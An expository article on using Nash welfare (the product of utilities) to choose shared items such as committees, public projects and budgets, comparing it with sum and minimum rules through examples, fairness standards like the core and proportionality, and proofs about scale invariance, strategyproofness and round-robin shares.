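# Choosing shared items by Nash welfare: zero utilities, the added one, and the scale of utilities

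## The task: choosing a set of items that everyone shares

Groups often have to choose several things at once that all their members will share. A town votes on which public projects to build, a society elects a committee, and a family picks a list of films for the winter. Social choice theory, a field between economics and computer science, studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. It treats these cases as a single problem, which is to choose a fair set of items given what each person wants and what the rules allow. One much-studied solution is to choose the set that gives the largest product of the members' utilities. Economists call this product Nash welfare, after John Nash, who proposed maximising it as a solution to bargaining problems.

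In 2016, a ballot in Durham, North Carolina, listed four proposals: a new school, a larger library, a renovated community college and a better museum. Fain, Munagala and Shah (2018), in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods*, imagine that the city can pay for only two of them, that slightly more than half of the voters want the school and the library, and that the rest want the college and the museum. Choosing the two projects with the most votes would fund the school and the library, leaving nearly half of the voters with nothing they wanted. Funding one project from each pair looks like a sensible compromise, but it is less obvious which general rule would lead to that choice.

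### Voters, items and what the rules allow

The model has n voters and a finite list of items. Each voter has a utility of zero or more for each item, and a voter's utility sum for a set is the total of their utilities for the items in it. Each item is either included in full or left out. The rules that determine which sets are feasible usually take one of three forms.

The simplest constraint on the set is a fixed number of items, k. Committee elections work this way, and voters often just mark the candidates they approve, so every utility is 1 or 0. Garg, Kulkarni and Murhekar (2021), in *On Fair and Efficient Allocations of Indivisible Public Goods*, add the example of a library that buys k books for its readers. The books may well outnumber the readers, whereas in a city election the voters outnumber the seats by thousands.

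Other groups face a list of issues and must choose exactly one option for each. A couple choosing a restaurant and then a film faces two issues. In *Fair Public Decision Making*, Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016) point out that having several decisions to make allows compromise, because one partner can get their preferred restaurant and the other their preferred film.

The third form is a budget. Every item has a cost, and the total cost of the chosen items must stay within a limit. An example is participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (Rey and Maly, 2023) reports that it began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in 1989 and has since spread to most countries. Warsaw's municipal ballot for 2023 had 138 projects on it. If every item costs the same, the budget only limits the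 number of items, and the problem is a committee election again.

The first two forms share a property. The members of any two committees of five can be paired so that replacing any one member of the first committee with their partner from the second still leaves a committee of five. The same holds for two complete lists of decisions, paired issue by issue. Mathematicians call structures with this exchange property matroids, and several fairness proofs depend on it because they swap one item at a time. The property can fail when items have different costs, because replacing a bench with a bridge may exceed the budget.

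The model makes two questionable simplifications. It adds up a person's utilities for the chosen items, so a second swimming pool is worth as much to a swimmer as the first. It also treats utilities as known, which they rarely are. Rey and Maly insist that a ballot is at best a proxy for what a voter wants, because people may vote strategically and few could put exact numbers on their wishes. An organiser who has only lists of approved projects might measure a voter's satisfaction by how many of those projects win or by how much money goes into them, and the two measures can lead to different choices.

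### Why envy drops out

Much of the theory of fair division concerns items that each go to one owner and benefit nobody else. The best-known standard there is envy-freeness, which requires that no one prefer another person's bundle to their own. When items are shared, every outcome meets this standard, even one that gives half the voters nothing they value, because all voters receive the same items. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, Alice likes Italian food and Bob likes Indian. If they end up in an Indian restaurant, Alice may well be unhappy, but she would gain nothing by trading places with Bob, because he is eating the same food.

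Dividing items among owners is a special case of shared choice. Each item becomes an issue with one option per person, and the option "this goes to Alice" has value only for Alice. Choosing one option per issue then assigns each item to a person. Any guarantee that holds for all issue-by-issue decisions therefore also holds for division, though division sometimes permits stronger guarantees.

Without envy, a standard of fairness has to compare what voters get with what they could have had, alone or as a group.

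### Sum, minimum and product

Suppose 100 voters choose 5 items from a list that has at least 5 items of type X and 5 of type Y. Eighty voters value each type X item at 1 and all other items at 0. The other 20 value each type Y item at 1 and all other items at 0. The voters must decide how many of the 5 items should be of type X.

| X items, Y items | Sum of utilities | Smallest utility | Product of utilities | Sum of logarithms |
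|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0 | 400 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| 4, 1 | 340 | 1 | 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ | 110.9 |
| 3, 2 | 280 | 2 | 1.5 × 10⁴⁴ | 101.8 |
| 2, 3 | 220 | 2 | 4.2 × 10³³ | 77.4 |
| 1, 4 | 160 | 1 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 27.7 |
| 0, 5 | 100 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |

The obvious approach is to maximise the sum of utilities. An X item adds 80 to the total and a Y item adds 20, so all five places go to X. *Fair Knapsack* (Fluschnik, Skowron and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a population split 51 to 49, where maximising the sum still gives everything to the 51 per cent. Real elections work in much the same way. According to Rey and Maly, the most common method in participatory budgeting considers projects from most votes to fewest and funds each one that still fits the budget.

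One can instead maximise the utility of the worst-off voter. Choosing three X and two Y gives every voter a utility of at least 2, and so does choosing two X and three Y. The two choices therefore tie, although the first gives a third item to eighty people and the second gives it to twenty. A refinement called leximin breaks the tie by comparing the utility of the worst-off voter, then the second worst-off, and so on, and it selects three X and two Y. It would make the same choice if 99 voters wanted X and one wanted Y.

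The product is largest at four X and one Y, where it equals 4⁸⁰ × 1²⁰. This split happens to match the four-to-one ratio of the two groups. Fain and colleagues describe the product as a natural tradeoff between the sum, which ignores fairness, and the minimum, which ignores efficiency.

Products of a hundred numbers are unwieldy, and most authors work with logarithms. Since log(a × b) = log a + log b, and since a larger number always has a larger logarithm, the set with the largest product is also the set with the largest value of

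log u₁(c) + log u₂(c) + ... + log uₙ(c),

where uᵢ(c) is voter i's utility sum for the set c. In this form one can read off what a change is worth. Going from four X and one Y to three X and two Y doubles the utility of twenty voters, which adds 20 × log 2, or about 13.9 with natural logarithms. It also takes eighty voters from 4 down to 3, which costs 80 × log(4/3), about 23.0. The change is a bad one by this measure. The logarithm of zero counts as minus infinity, so any set that leaves somebody with nothing comes last; that is no help when every feasible set does so, and Fluschnik and colleagues for this reason add one to each utility sum before they multiply.

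### Yardsticks for an outcome

Whether four and one is better than five and none, or three and two, depends on what we require of a fair outcome. Some fairness tests in the literature are considerably stronger than others.

**Pareto optimality** is the weakest test. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other feasible outcome gives some voter more without giving another voter less. All six rows of the table pass, because one more X always means one fewer Y. The test rules out waste but does not assess how utility is divided among voters.

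A voter's **proportional share** is the highest utility the voter could get from any feasible set, divided by the number of voters. Here it is 5/100, or 0.05, for everyone. Choosing five X and no Y doesn't give everyone this share, since twenty voters get zero. Every split with at least one item of each type does, including one X and four Y, which is hard to defend to the eighty voters who want X. When voters far outnumber items, a single item gives a voter many times the proportional share, so meeting the requirement takes little more than giving each voter something.

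With few voters, proportionality can be too strict. Garg and colleagues give an example with two voters and six items, three of which please only the first voter and three only the second. The voters must choose three items. Each has a proportional share of 1.5, but any choice leaves one of them with 1 or less.

The **core** extends the idea from single voters to groups. Let S be a group with |S| members and c the chosen set. In the definition of Fain and colleagues, the group has an objection if there is a feasible set d such that

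(|S|/n) · uᵢ(d) ≥ uᵢ(c) for every voter i in S,

with a strict inequality for at least one of them. An outcome is in the core if no group has an objection. The group may propose any feasible set, as though it ran the whole election, but has to scale down what it would gain to its share of the population. A single voter can object exactly when she gets less than her proportional share. The electorate as a whole can object exactly when the outcome is not Pareto optimal. So the core includes both earlier tests, and it covers all the groups in between.

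In the example, the eighty could propose five X, which counts for 0.8 × 5 = 4. They therefore have a valid objection if the chosen set has only three X, but not if it has four. The twenty could propose five Y, which counts for 0.2 × 5 = 1, so they must get at least one Y. Four X and one Y is the only choice that satisfies both groups, and no mixed group can object to it either.

Both groups' claims can be met here because 80 and 20 per cent of five places are whole numbers. If the groups were 70 and 30 per cent, their claims would be 3.5 and 1.5 places. No split of five whole items would meet both, and the core would be empty.

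Fain and colleagues therefore define an **approximate core** with two kinds of slack. An outcome is in the (δ, α)-core if no group S has a feasible set d such that

(|S|/n) · uᵢ(d) ≥ (1 + δ) · uᵢ(c) + α for every voter i in S,

again with at least one strict inequality. The multiplicative slack δ is a percentage by which the alternative must beat the outcome. The additive slack α is a fixed amount on top, and its unit is the voter's favourite item, because the definition presupposes utilities rescaled to make that item worth 1. Back with 80 and 20, the outcome with three X and two Y is not in the core, but it passes with α = 1, or with δ = 1/3 and no additive slack.

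Five X and no Y also passes with α = 1, because the twenty's best alternative counts for exactly 1, which does not exceed zero by more than 1. No value of δ alone would make it pass, since any multiple of zero is still zero. An additive slack of one item is small for a large group with a lot to gain, but it can cover the entire claim of a group entitled to about one item.

Work on committees mostly uses another version of the core, in which the group's budget shrinks but its utilities stay the same. Goel, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election*, explain it in terms of money. Each of the n voters holds one dollar, and each of the k seats costs n/k dollars. A group has an objection if its members can pool their dollars and buy a smaller committee that every one of them strictly prefers. With 70 and 30 voters, a seat costs 20 dollars, so the larger group can afford three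 seats and the smaller group one. Giving the larger group four seats and the smaller group one is then stable, and so is a split of three and two, although the core with scaled utilities was empty.

Whether some committee always belongs to this scaled-budget core under approval ballots was a long-standing open question. *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) proves that one always does. The AI model GPT-6 Astra found both the voting rule and the proof. The result does not extend to finer utilities. Rey and Maly report an election with values of 0, 1 and 2 in which there is an objection to every committee.

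The scaled-budget core can also be stricter than the scaled-utility core, as a variant of an example from Goel and colleagues shows. Three voters choose 18 items. Six items please both voter 1 and voter 2, six please only voter 1, six only voter 2, and twelve only voter 3. The largest product gives each voter a utility of 8, by choosing all six joint items, two each for voters 1 and 2, and eight for voter 3. With scaled utilities, voters 1 and 2 cannot complain, because their best joint proposal gives them 12 each, and two thirds of 12 is only 8. With a scaled budget, they can complain, because two thirds of the 18 places is 12, which is enough for the six joint items and three more for each of them, giving each a utility of 9.

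*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) introduced **justified representation**, which requires much less. If k items are to be chosen and at least n/k voters approve some item in common, then at least one of those voters must get an approved item. The rationale is that n/k voters make up one seat's worth of the electorate. In the example n/k is 20, so the twenty Y voters just qualify. Choosing five X and no Y therefore fails, while any mixed split passes. With 81 X voters and 19 Y voters, five X would pass this test but would not be in the core with scaled utilities, where the nineteen still have a claim worth 0.95 against an outcome worth nothing to them. Justified representation also never requires more than one item for a group, however large. Aziz and colleagues proved that some committee always satisfies it.

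## Why multiply utilities

In the example with 80 and 20 voters, the split with the largest product of utilities was also the only one in the core, but that could be a coincidence. The general case for multiplying utilities is based partly on axioms that go back to a short paper about two people trading, and partly on a theorem about which outcomes groups can object to.

### Two people and a bargain

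Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two people should expect from a chance to cooperate when several deals would benefit both. In one of the paper's examples, Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. They can swap goods but have no money. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box, and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. The product of their gains is 60, and no other swap gives a larger product.

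The 12 and the 5 do not mean that Bill got the better deal, because the two people's utilities need not be in the same unit. Nash measured utility from choices between gambles, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had proposed. If a person is indifferent between a knife for certain and a coin toss between a pen and nothing, the knife is worth half as much to that person as the pen. Such choices determine a person's utilities except for the unit and the zero, which can be chosen freely, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit use different units and zeros for temperature. Nash set the zero at the outcome in which the two fail to agree and let each person's unit be arbitrary.

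Every possible deal then corresponds to a point in the plane, with Bill's utility on one axis and Jack's on the other. Nash let the two randomize between deals, so any point on the line between two available points is also available, which makes the set of points convex. A solution picks one point from each such set, and Nash imposed three conditions on it. Weak Pareto optimality requires that no other available point give both people more. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, as it is now called, requires that the solution stay the same when other points are removed from the set. Symmetry requires that both people get the same utility if the set is unchanged when they trade places. Textbooks usually add scale invariance as a fourth axiom. Nash did not number it, because it follows from the view that the unit of utility is arbitrary.

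Only the point with the largest product meets these conditions. The proof starts by choosing the two units so that this point becomes (1, 1). No available point can then have utilities adding up to more than 2. If one did, the two people could move a small step from (1, 1) towards it, to a point (1 + a, 1 + b) with a + b above zero. The product there is 1 + a + b + ab. For a small enough step, ab is negligible next to a + b, so the product would exceed 1, which is impossible because the largest available product is 1.

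The whole set therefore lies on one side of the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. We can enclose it in a large square that is symmetric between the two people and has one side on that line. If every point in the square were available, symmetry would require equal utilities, and Pareto optimality would then require (1, 1). Removing the points outside the set leaves (1, 1) available, so it remains the solution by independence of irrelevant alternatives. Changing the units back turns (1, 1) into the original point with the largest product of utilities.

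Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms also leaves exactly one solution. It gives each person the same fraction of the most that he or she could gain without pushing anyone below zero, as Moulin explains in *Cardinal Welfarism*. Like Nash's solution, it is scale invariant, but it depends on the whole set of possible deals, including those far from the chosen one. In Moulin's example of two companies that share a shop, maximizing the product gives them gains of 17,500 and 35,000 dollars in sales, while equalizing the fractions gives them about 16,000 and 38,000.

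For two bargainers it is hard to say which is fairer, but with many voters the difference is much larger. Suppose the 80 and 20 voters from the earlier example share a budget of five units, which they can divide between X and Y in any proportion. Each voter could get at most 5, so giving everyone an equal fraction of their maximum means 2.5 units for X and 2.5 for Y, however many voters are on each side. The product has one factor for each voter, so maximizing it gives a division that depends on how many voters are on each side.

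### From bargainers to voters

Most of Nash's conditions make at least as much sense for an electorate as for bargainers. Pareto optimality applies unchanged. Symmetry, which for Nash expressed equal skill at bargaining, now means that votes count equally whoever casts them. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that if the city strikes a losing project off the list, the winning projects still win. Scale invariance means that a resident who scores projects out of 100 has no more influence than a neighbour who scores them out of 10.

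The coin tosses are more of a problem, because without them Nash's axioms, as he wrote them, contradict one another when items must be chosen whole. Suppose that two neighbours can choose at most one of two items. A is worth 2 to the first neighbour and 1 to the second, and B is worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second. The situation is symmetric, so Nash's symmetry condition requires equal utilities. Without a lottery, the neighbours can get equal utilities only by choosing nothing, which violates Pareto optimality. The two items tie on the product of utilities, which is 2 for each.

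The choice of zero also needs a different justification when residents vote. In two-person bargaining, both people return to zero if either refuses to sign, so zero describes an outcome that could happen. A resident who dislikes the result of a vote cannot force a return to zero.

Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura offered a justification for multiplying utilities in *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979). They allowed any number of people and asked for a ranking of outcomes rather than a single chosen point, so ties cause no problem. Society judges each outcome by how far it raises each person above an origin, an outcome among the worst imaginable for everybody, which replaces the failed negotiation as the point of comparison. They required the ranking to satisfy Pareto optimality, equal treatment of persons, continuity, and a version of independence. This independence condition says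 that the ranking of outcomes x and y may depend only on how people compare x, y, the origin and gambles among the three.

These comparisons reveal ratios and nothing more. Someone for whom x is twice as far above the origin as y will be indifferent between y for certain and a coin toss between x and the origin. Kaneko and Nakamura proved that the only ranking to meet all their conditions compares the values of

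log(u₁(x) − u₁(o)) + log(u₂(x) − u₂(o)) + ... + log(uₙ(x) − uₙ(o)),

where o is the origin. This is Nash welfare with every utility measured from o. When people choose shared items, the usual origin is the outcome in which none of the items goes ahead. It is a natural reference point, though hardly the worst state that a resident could imagine.

### Utilities without a common unit

Scale invariance does most of the work in these results, and for a large class of rules one can see directly why it leads to the logarithm. Suppose that a rule ranks outcomes by

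g(u₁) + g(u₂) + ... + g(uₙ),

where g is some continuous increasing function. Maximising the sum of utilities uses g(u) = u, and maximising the product uses g(u) = log u. The class is less special than it looks. According to Moulin, a continuous ranking must take this form if voters who are indifferent between two outcomes have no influence on how the two compare.

Consider a change that raises voter 1 from utility a to b and lowers voter 2 by just enough to keep the total the same. Voter 1's contribution to the total rises by g(b) − g(a), and voter 2's falls by that amount. Now multiply all of voter 1's utilities by some positive number λ. Under a scale-invariant rule the two outcomes must still tie, and nothing has happened to voter 2. It follows that

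g(λb) − g(λa) = g(b) − g(a).

So the value of raising a utility from a to b depends only on the ratio of b to a. Going from 1 to 2 counts for as much as going from 5 to 10, and going from 1 to 4 counts for twice as much, because it is two doublings. If h(r) is the value of multiplying someone's utility by r, then h(rs) = h(r) + h(s), and the only continuous increasing functions with this property are positive multiples of the logarithm. Moulin adds that even without assuming that the rule adds up a function of each utility, independence of individual scales singles out the product among all the functions of voters' utilities that the chapter considers.

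Rescaling some voters' utilities can change which selection has the largest sum. In the example with whole items, suppose the 20 Y voters multiply all their utilities by ten. A Y item now adds 200 to the sum and an X item adds 80, so all five places go to Y. If the rule maximises the smallest utility instead, the Y voters could get four of the five places by dividing their utilities by ten. Either change multiplies every product in the table by the same factor, so four X and one Y still has the largest product.

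Adding utilities therefore makes sense only if one person's unit is as large as another's. Moulin finds that plausible for some things, such as the distance from people's homes to a fire station or the amount of a vitamin they need, but not for a taste for cake or art. An advantage of the sum is that it doesn't matter where each voter's zero is set. Adding a constant to one voter's utilities raises every outcome's total by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking by sum, but it can change the ranking by product.

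### Why no group can object when the budget is divisible

Showing that the result is fair to groups requires an argument separate from the axioms about units. Fain and colleagues describe this argument as folklore. It applies when items can be funded in part, or when money can be spread over them in any proportions.

Let c be the feasible outcome with the largest product, and d any other. Because everything is divisible, the group could spend a small fraction t of its budget as in d and the rest as in c. Voter i's utility would change from uᵢ(c) to uᵢ(c) + t(uᵢ(d) − uᵢ(c)). For very small t, the logarithm of that utility changes by about t(uᵢ(d) − uᵢ(c))/uᵢ(c). Since c already has the largest sum of logarithms, these changes cannot add up to more than zero. Dividing by t and moving the n terms equal to −1 to the other side gives

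u₁(d)/u₁(c) + u₂(d)/u₂(c) + ... + uₙ(d)/uₙ(c) ≤ n.

None of these fractions has a zero denominator. As long as each voter values something on offer, some mixture gives everyone a positive utility, so the outcome with the largest product does too.

Switching from c to any alternative multiplies voters' utilities by at most 1 on average. Suppose a group S had an objection, in the sense of the core with scaled utilities, and proposed d. Each member's ratio uᵢ(d)/uᵢ(c) would be at least n/|S|, and at least one would be higher, so the members' ratios would add up to more than n. The other voters' ratios are never negative, so the sum over all n voters would also exceed n, which is impossible because the average ratio is at most 1. So no group has an objection, and c is in the core.

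In the 80/20 example with five divisible units, the largest product comes from spending 4 on X and 1 on Y. An alternative that spends x on X and 5 − x on Y has the ratio sum

80 · x/4 + 20 · (5 − x)/1 = 20x + 100 − 20x = 100.

The ratio sum is exactly n, whatever x is. Spending 3 on X and 2 on Y would fail the test, because switching to 5 and 0 would give the eighty alone a ratio sum of 80 · 5/3, or about 133. With 70 and 30 voters, the product is largest when 3.5 is spent on X and 1.5 on Y. This divisible choice is in the core, although no choice of five whole items was in the core for that electorate.

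The same calculation gives a reason to prefer the logarithm that does not depend on units. If the voters maximise the sum of the square roots of their utilities, the budget is split 16 to 1, which leaves the twenty Y voters with about 0.3 units when they could claim 1. If they minimise the sum of 1/u instead, the split is 2 to 1, and the other eighty voters get 3.3 units when they could claim 4. The logarithm lies between these two functions and gives 4 to 1, so each group gets its share. *Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2021) cites a general result by Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong. Among the rules that add up one function of each voter's utility, only the one that uses the logarithm, and so maximises the product, always gives like-minded groups their share.

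When tastes overlap, the result of maximising the product no longer depends only on the size of each camp. In an example from Moulin, five people share a radio with five stations, a to e. One person likes only a, another likes only b, and the other three each like a different pair of c, d and e. Maximising the sum of utilities means never playing a or b. Equalising utilities gives everyone a station they like two sevenths of the time, which Moulin thinks is too generous to the two with narrow tastes. Maximising the product plays each station a fifth of the time, so those two hear a station they like a fifth of the time and the other three do two fifths of the time.

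The result also has an economic interpretation. Economists have long imagined a market for shared goods in which each person faces personal prices and everyone has the same budget. In a Lindahl equilibrium, everyone would choose to buy the same bundle at their own prices. Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, in *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions*, set out the proof that when utilities add up as they do here, three conditions select the same divisible outcomes: having the largest product of utilities, satisfying the ratio inequality above, and being a Lindahl equilibrium. Several outcomes may qualify, but each voter gets the same utility in all of them.

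All of this relies on being able to move slightly from c towards d. With whole items, the smallest step is to swap one item for another, and maximizing the plain product can then give an outcome far from the core.

### Incentives to contribute and to tell the truth

A fair rule is of limited use if people have good reason to avoid it or to lie when they use it. Maximizing the product of utilities does rather well on both counts, at least with divisible money.

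Italian taxpayers may direct 0.5 per cent of their income tax to one non-profit, and in 2017 more than 10 million did so. Brandl and colleagues ask what would happen if taxpayers could list every organisation they approve of. Choosing the distribution with the largest sum of utilities would usually send all the money to the organisation on the most lists. Anyone who thought that organisation worthless would have no reason to take part.

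The version of Nash welfare that Brandl and colleagues study raises each person's utility to the power of their contribution before multiplying, so a person who gives twice as much counts as two people. In one of their examples, two people contribute one unit of money each. The first values only project a, at 1 per unit spent. The second values project a at 1 and project b at 3. The product is largest when a gets 1.5 and b gets 0.5.

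We can divide that distribution into what each person pays for. The first contributor's whole unit goes to a. The second contributor gets half their utility from a and half from b, so half of their money goes to each. Brandl and colleagues prove that if everyone divides their contribution in proportion to the utility they get from each project, the payments always add up to the distribution with the largest product, and nobody pays for a project that they value at zero. Maximizing the sum of utilities in this example would put both units into b, including the money of the first contributor, who values b at zero.

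Contributors also benefit from taking part. Without the first contributor, the second would put everything into b. By adding one unit, the first gets 1.5 units spent on a. The main theorem of Brandl and colleagues is that money for the projects a person finds acceptable always grows by at least what that person puts in. They knew of no other efficient rule that has this property for any number of projects. The guarantee does not extend to a person's favourite project, and no efficient rule can guarantee that in general. For example, if two donors each have a pet project that they like slightly more than a joint one, both are better off if all their money goes to the joint one.

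Voters can still gain by misreporting when the product is maximized. In another example from Brandl and colleagues, four voters approve {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} and {c}. With honest ballots, the product is largest when c gets about 64 per cent of the budget and a and b get about 18 per cent each, so the voter who approves a and c sees about 82 per cent spent on them. If this voter names only a, the largest product splits the budget equally between a and c, and the whole budget goes to projects the voter approves. The misreport works because the other voters' ballots still secure funding for c.

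Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) prove in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* that a voter who lies in this way can at most double their utility. The proof uses the ratio inequality again. Let c be the honest outcome and d the outcome after one voter's lie. They show that the lie can shrink the product of the other voters' utilities by a factor of at most e, about 2.718, so the other n − 1 ratios uⱼ(d)/uⱼ(c) add up to more than n − 2. If the liar's own ratio were 2 or more, the total would exceed n, which the inequality rules out. Similarly, no group can lie so that every member more than doubles their utility.

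Under the product, lying can at most double a voter's utility, and the alternatives are worse. An earlier theorem shows that no rule can be at once efficient, immune to lying and sure to give every voter something. Aziz and colleagues find that under three other rules, including the one that maximises the smallest utility, the possible gain from lying grows in proportion to the number of voters or of projects. They also show that no rule that maximises a sum of strictly concave functions of the utilities can improve on this factor of two, so replacing the logarithm with another such function would not help. In their simulations, some voter could gain by lying in almost every election under the product, but the gains were small.

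### Intensity, the zero and shared harms

A rule that ignores units also ignores how much is at stake for each person. Maximising the product leads to the same choice whether the 20 Y voters would mildly enjoy a Y item or depend on it for their health. In one of Moulin's examples, five boats are sinking and a rescuer can reach only one. To maximise the product, the rescuer would draw lots, with chances in proportion to the number of people on board. Moulin thinks nobody would hesitate to go to the fullest boat, which maximises the sum. In another example, the stations on a shared radio carry news from the listeners' home towns, and each town's news meets a need. Moulin finds equal time for each station the most sensible choice in that case.

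Moulin thinks the right rule depends on what the utilities measure. When they measure taste, nobody can check a voter's claim to care ten times as much as her neighbours, and a rule that ignores such claims gives voters no reason to make them. The product of utilities still reflects the relative strength of each voter's own wishes, such as valuing a pool three times as much as a bench. When the stakes are a matter of fact, as with illness or danger, a group can give the people concerned more weight by raising their utilities to a higher power, as Brandl and colleagues do for larger contributions. These weights keep the rule scale invariant, but someone has to choose and justify them.

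The product's dependence on where zero utility is set is harder to defend. Moulin discusses the location of a facility, such as a post office, on a street that runs from 0 to 1. In a simple case, one resident lives at 0, another lives at 1/2, and both want the facility close. If utility is 1 minus the distance to the facility, the product is largest at 1/4, midway between them. But one could just as well give a resident zero utility when the facility is as far away as the street allows. For the resident at 1/2, that distance is only 1/2, and the product is then largest at 1/2, where that resident lives. The sum of utilities is the same everywhere between the two homes under either definition.

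Under the product, as Moulin notes, a voter therefore always gains by persuading others that his or her zero should be higher. The defence is that some problems have a natural zero. If voters choose from a list of new projects, each project can only add to what they have, and the outcome with no projects is the same for all of them. This defence is weaker than Nash's argument, in which the zero was a threat that either side could carry out. It also fails when some options would leave people worse off than they are now.

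Cookson and colleagues show why shared harms, such as landfills and power plants, can't be treated like parks with the signs reversed. Maximising the product of people's disutilities would be absurd, and minimising it fails too, because the product is zero whenever a single person escapes harm, whatever happens to the rest. The core is also harder to apply, because a group that proposes its own landfill site may expose outsiders to the smell, whereas a group that proposes its own park does no damage to anyone else.

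One can still reverse the ratio inequality, requiring that a switch to any alternative multiply people's costs by at least 1 on average. Cookson and colleagues test this with three people and a lottery between two harms. Harm 1 hurts the first two people, and harm 2 hurts only the third. If everyone must bear some risk, the reversed inequality forces a probability of 2/3 on harm 1. If harm 1 instead hurts k people and harm 2 still hurts one, the probability of harm 1 is k/(k + 1), so a larger group is more likely to be harmed.

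The reversed condition works better when, for every person, there is an option that puts all the harm on that person alone, as when people divide chores. For other cases, Cookson and colleagues propose a rule that first converts the harms into benefits, and prove that it satisfies one version of the core. In the example, a person's utility can be defined as how much better off they are than under the option worst for them. The first two people then gain from harm 2, and the third gains from harm 1. The product of these utilities is largest when harm 1 has a probability of only 1/3, as one would expect if each person controlled a third of the lottery.

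## What to do when some voters get nothing

The proof that maximizing the product of utilities gives an outcome in the core works for a divisible budget but does not carry over to whole items. For whole items, maximizing the product still gives weaker guarantees that protect individual voters. These guarantees are most useful when a few people have many decisions to make, such as a family choosing its films for the winter. In a city election they offer almost no protection, and the product can be zero for every set that the rules allow.

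### Taking turns as a benchmark

Suppose n voters must choose one option for each of m issues. In a simple procedure called round robin, voters take turns, each deciding one issue outright. Freeman and Conitzer (2016), in *Nash Welfare and Round Robin Share*, asked what round robin guarantees a voter and whether the product guarantees as much. Conitzer and colleagues continued this work and compared the product with the following standards.

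An outcome satisfies **proportionality up to one issue** if every voter could reach her proportional share by getting her favourite option on one more issue.

A voter's **round robin share** is the utility she can guarantee herself when the n voters take turns deciding issues, even if she always goes last. Suppose the issues are ranked from highest to lowest by the value of her favourite option on each. In the worst case, the others decide her top n − 1 issues against her before her first turn, the next n − 1 before her second, and so on. Her share is therefore the total value of her favourite options on the issues ranked n, 2n, 3n and so on.

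The **pessimistic proportional share** lets her decide equally many issues, m/n rounded down, but assumes that they are the ones she cares about least.

In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two voters face eight issues. The first values winning each issue at 1. The second wants the opposite outcome on four of them, also valued at 1 each, and is indifferent about the rest. The first voter's proportional, round robin and pessimistic shares are all 4, while the second voter's are 2, 2 and 0. If the first voter wins every issue, the second gets 0. Winning one issue would raise him only to 1, below his proportional share of 2, so the outcome fails proportionality up to one issue. The outcome with the largest product of utilities gives the second voter the four issues he cares about, and both voters end up with 4.

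Conitzer and colleagues prove that the outcome with the largest product is always Pareto optimal and proportional up to one issue. The proof of proportionality relies on scale invariance. Suppose that c has the largest product and gives every voter something, but that voter 1 would stay below her proportional share even if any one issue were changed in her favor. Rescaling a voter's utilities changes neither which outcome has the largest product nor whether voter 1 falls short in this way. We can therefore choose units in which voter 1's proportional share is 1 and every other voter's total utility from c is 1. The product at c is then u, voter 1's total utility from c.

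If voter 1 decided every issue, her utility would be n. She has less than 1, so switching all the issues to her favourite options would gain her more than n − 1. The other n − 1 voters get only n − 1 in total from all the issues. So on at least one issue, her gain g from a switch exceeds d, the total that the others get from that issue.

Now switch that issue alone. Voter 1 has u + g, which is still below 1 by assumption. The others lose at most d between them. Their product was 1, and it falls furthest if one person bears the whole loss, because (1 − a)(1 − b) = 1 − a − b + ab, which is at least 1 − (a + b). The new product is therefore at least

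(u + g)(1 − d) > (u + d)(1 − d) = u + d(1 − u − d) ≥ u.

The last step holds because u + d < u + g < 1. So the switch raises the product, which is impossible if c had the largest product.

Maximizing the product meets the other two standards only approximately. Conitzer and colleagues show that it gives each voter at least 1/n of her round robin share, and therefore at least 1/n of her pessimistic share, which is never larger. This guarantee is weak when n is large, and they show that it cannot be improved by more than a factor of about log n.

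One version of their example has 100 voters and 100 issues, each with options A and B. Voter 1 values A at 1 and B at 0.0006 on every issue. On each of issues 2 to 100, B is worth 1 to a different one of the other voters. On issue 1, B is worth 0.03 to all 99 of them. Taking turns would guarantee voter 1 a utility of 1, but the product of utilities is largest when B wins every issue, which leaves her with 0.06. Choosing A on issue 1 would multiply her utility by almost 18, but it would also lower the utility of each of the other 99 voters from 1.03 to 1, which divides the product of their utilities by 1.03⁹⁹, or about 18.7.

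Taking turns meets all three standards, but it can leave every voter worse off than maximising the product would. Suppose two voters face two issues. On one issue, the first voter has a favourite option worth 1 to her and nothing to the second. On the other issue, the roles are reversed. Each issue also has a compromise worth 2/3 to both voters. Taking turns gives each voter one favourite and a total utility of 1. Maximising the product selects both compromises, which gives each voter 4/3.

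### Choosing k shared items

Garg and colleagues extend these results to groups that choose k items from a longer list, when k is at least the number of voters, n. A voter can then gain an item only if the group drops another, so proportionality up to one item allows her one swap. The round robin share becomes the value of her best k/n items, with k/n rounded down, because one voter's use of a shared item leaves it available to the others.

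The outcome with the largest product is again Pareto optimal, proportional up to one item, and worth at least 1/n of the round robin share to every voter. Garg and colleagues add that each voter gets at least 1/(2n − 1) of her proportional share, or a fifth of it when there are three voters. Proportionality up to one item does not guarantee this, even for a Pareto optimal outcome. Suppose two voters choose two of three items, and the first voter likes only two of the items while the second likes only the third. Choosing the first voter's two items is Pareto optimal but leaves the second voter with nothing. It is still proportional up to one item, since one swap would give the second voter 1, and her proportional share is 1/2. The outcome with the largest product includes one item for each voter.

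Leximin does better still on these measures. If we first scale utilities so that everyone's round robin share is 1, leximin gives every voter at least that share and more than half of the proportional share. It is also Pareto optimal and proportional up to one item. Someone who cares only about guarantees to individuals therefore has little reason to prefer the Nash product. The reason to prefer the product is that, unlike leximin, it takes group size into account.

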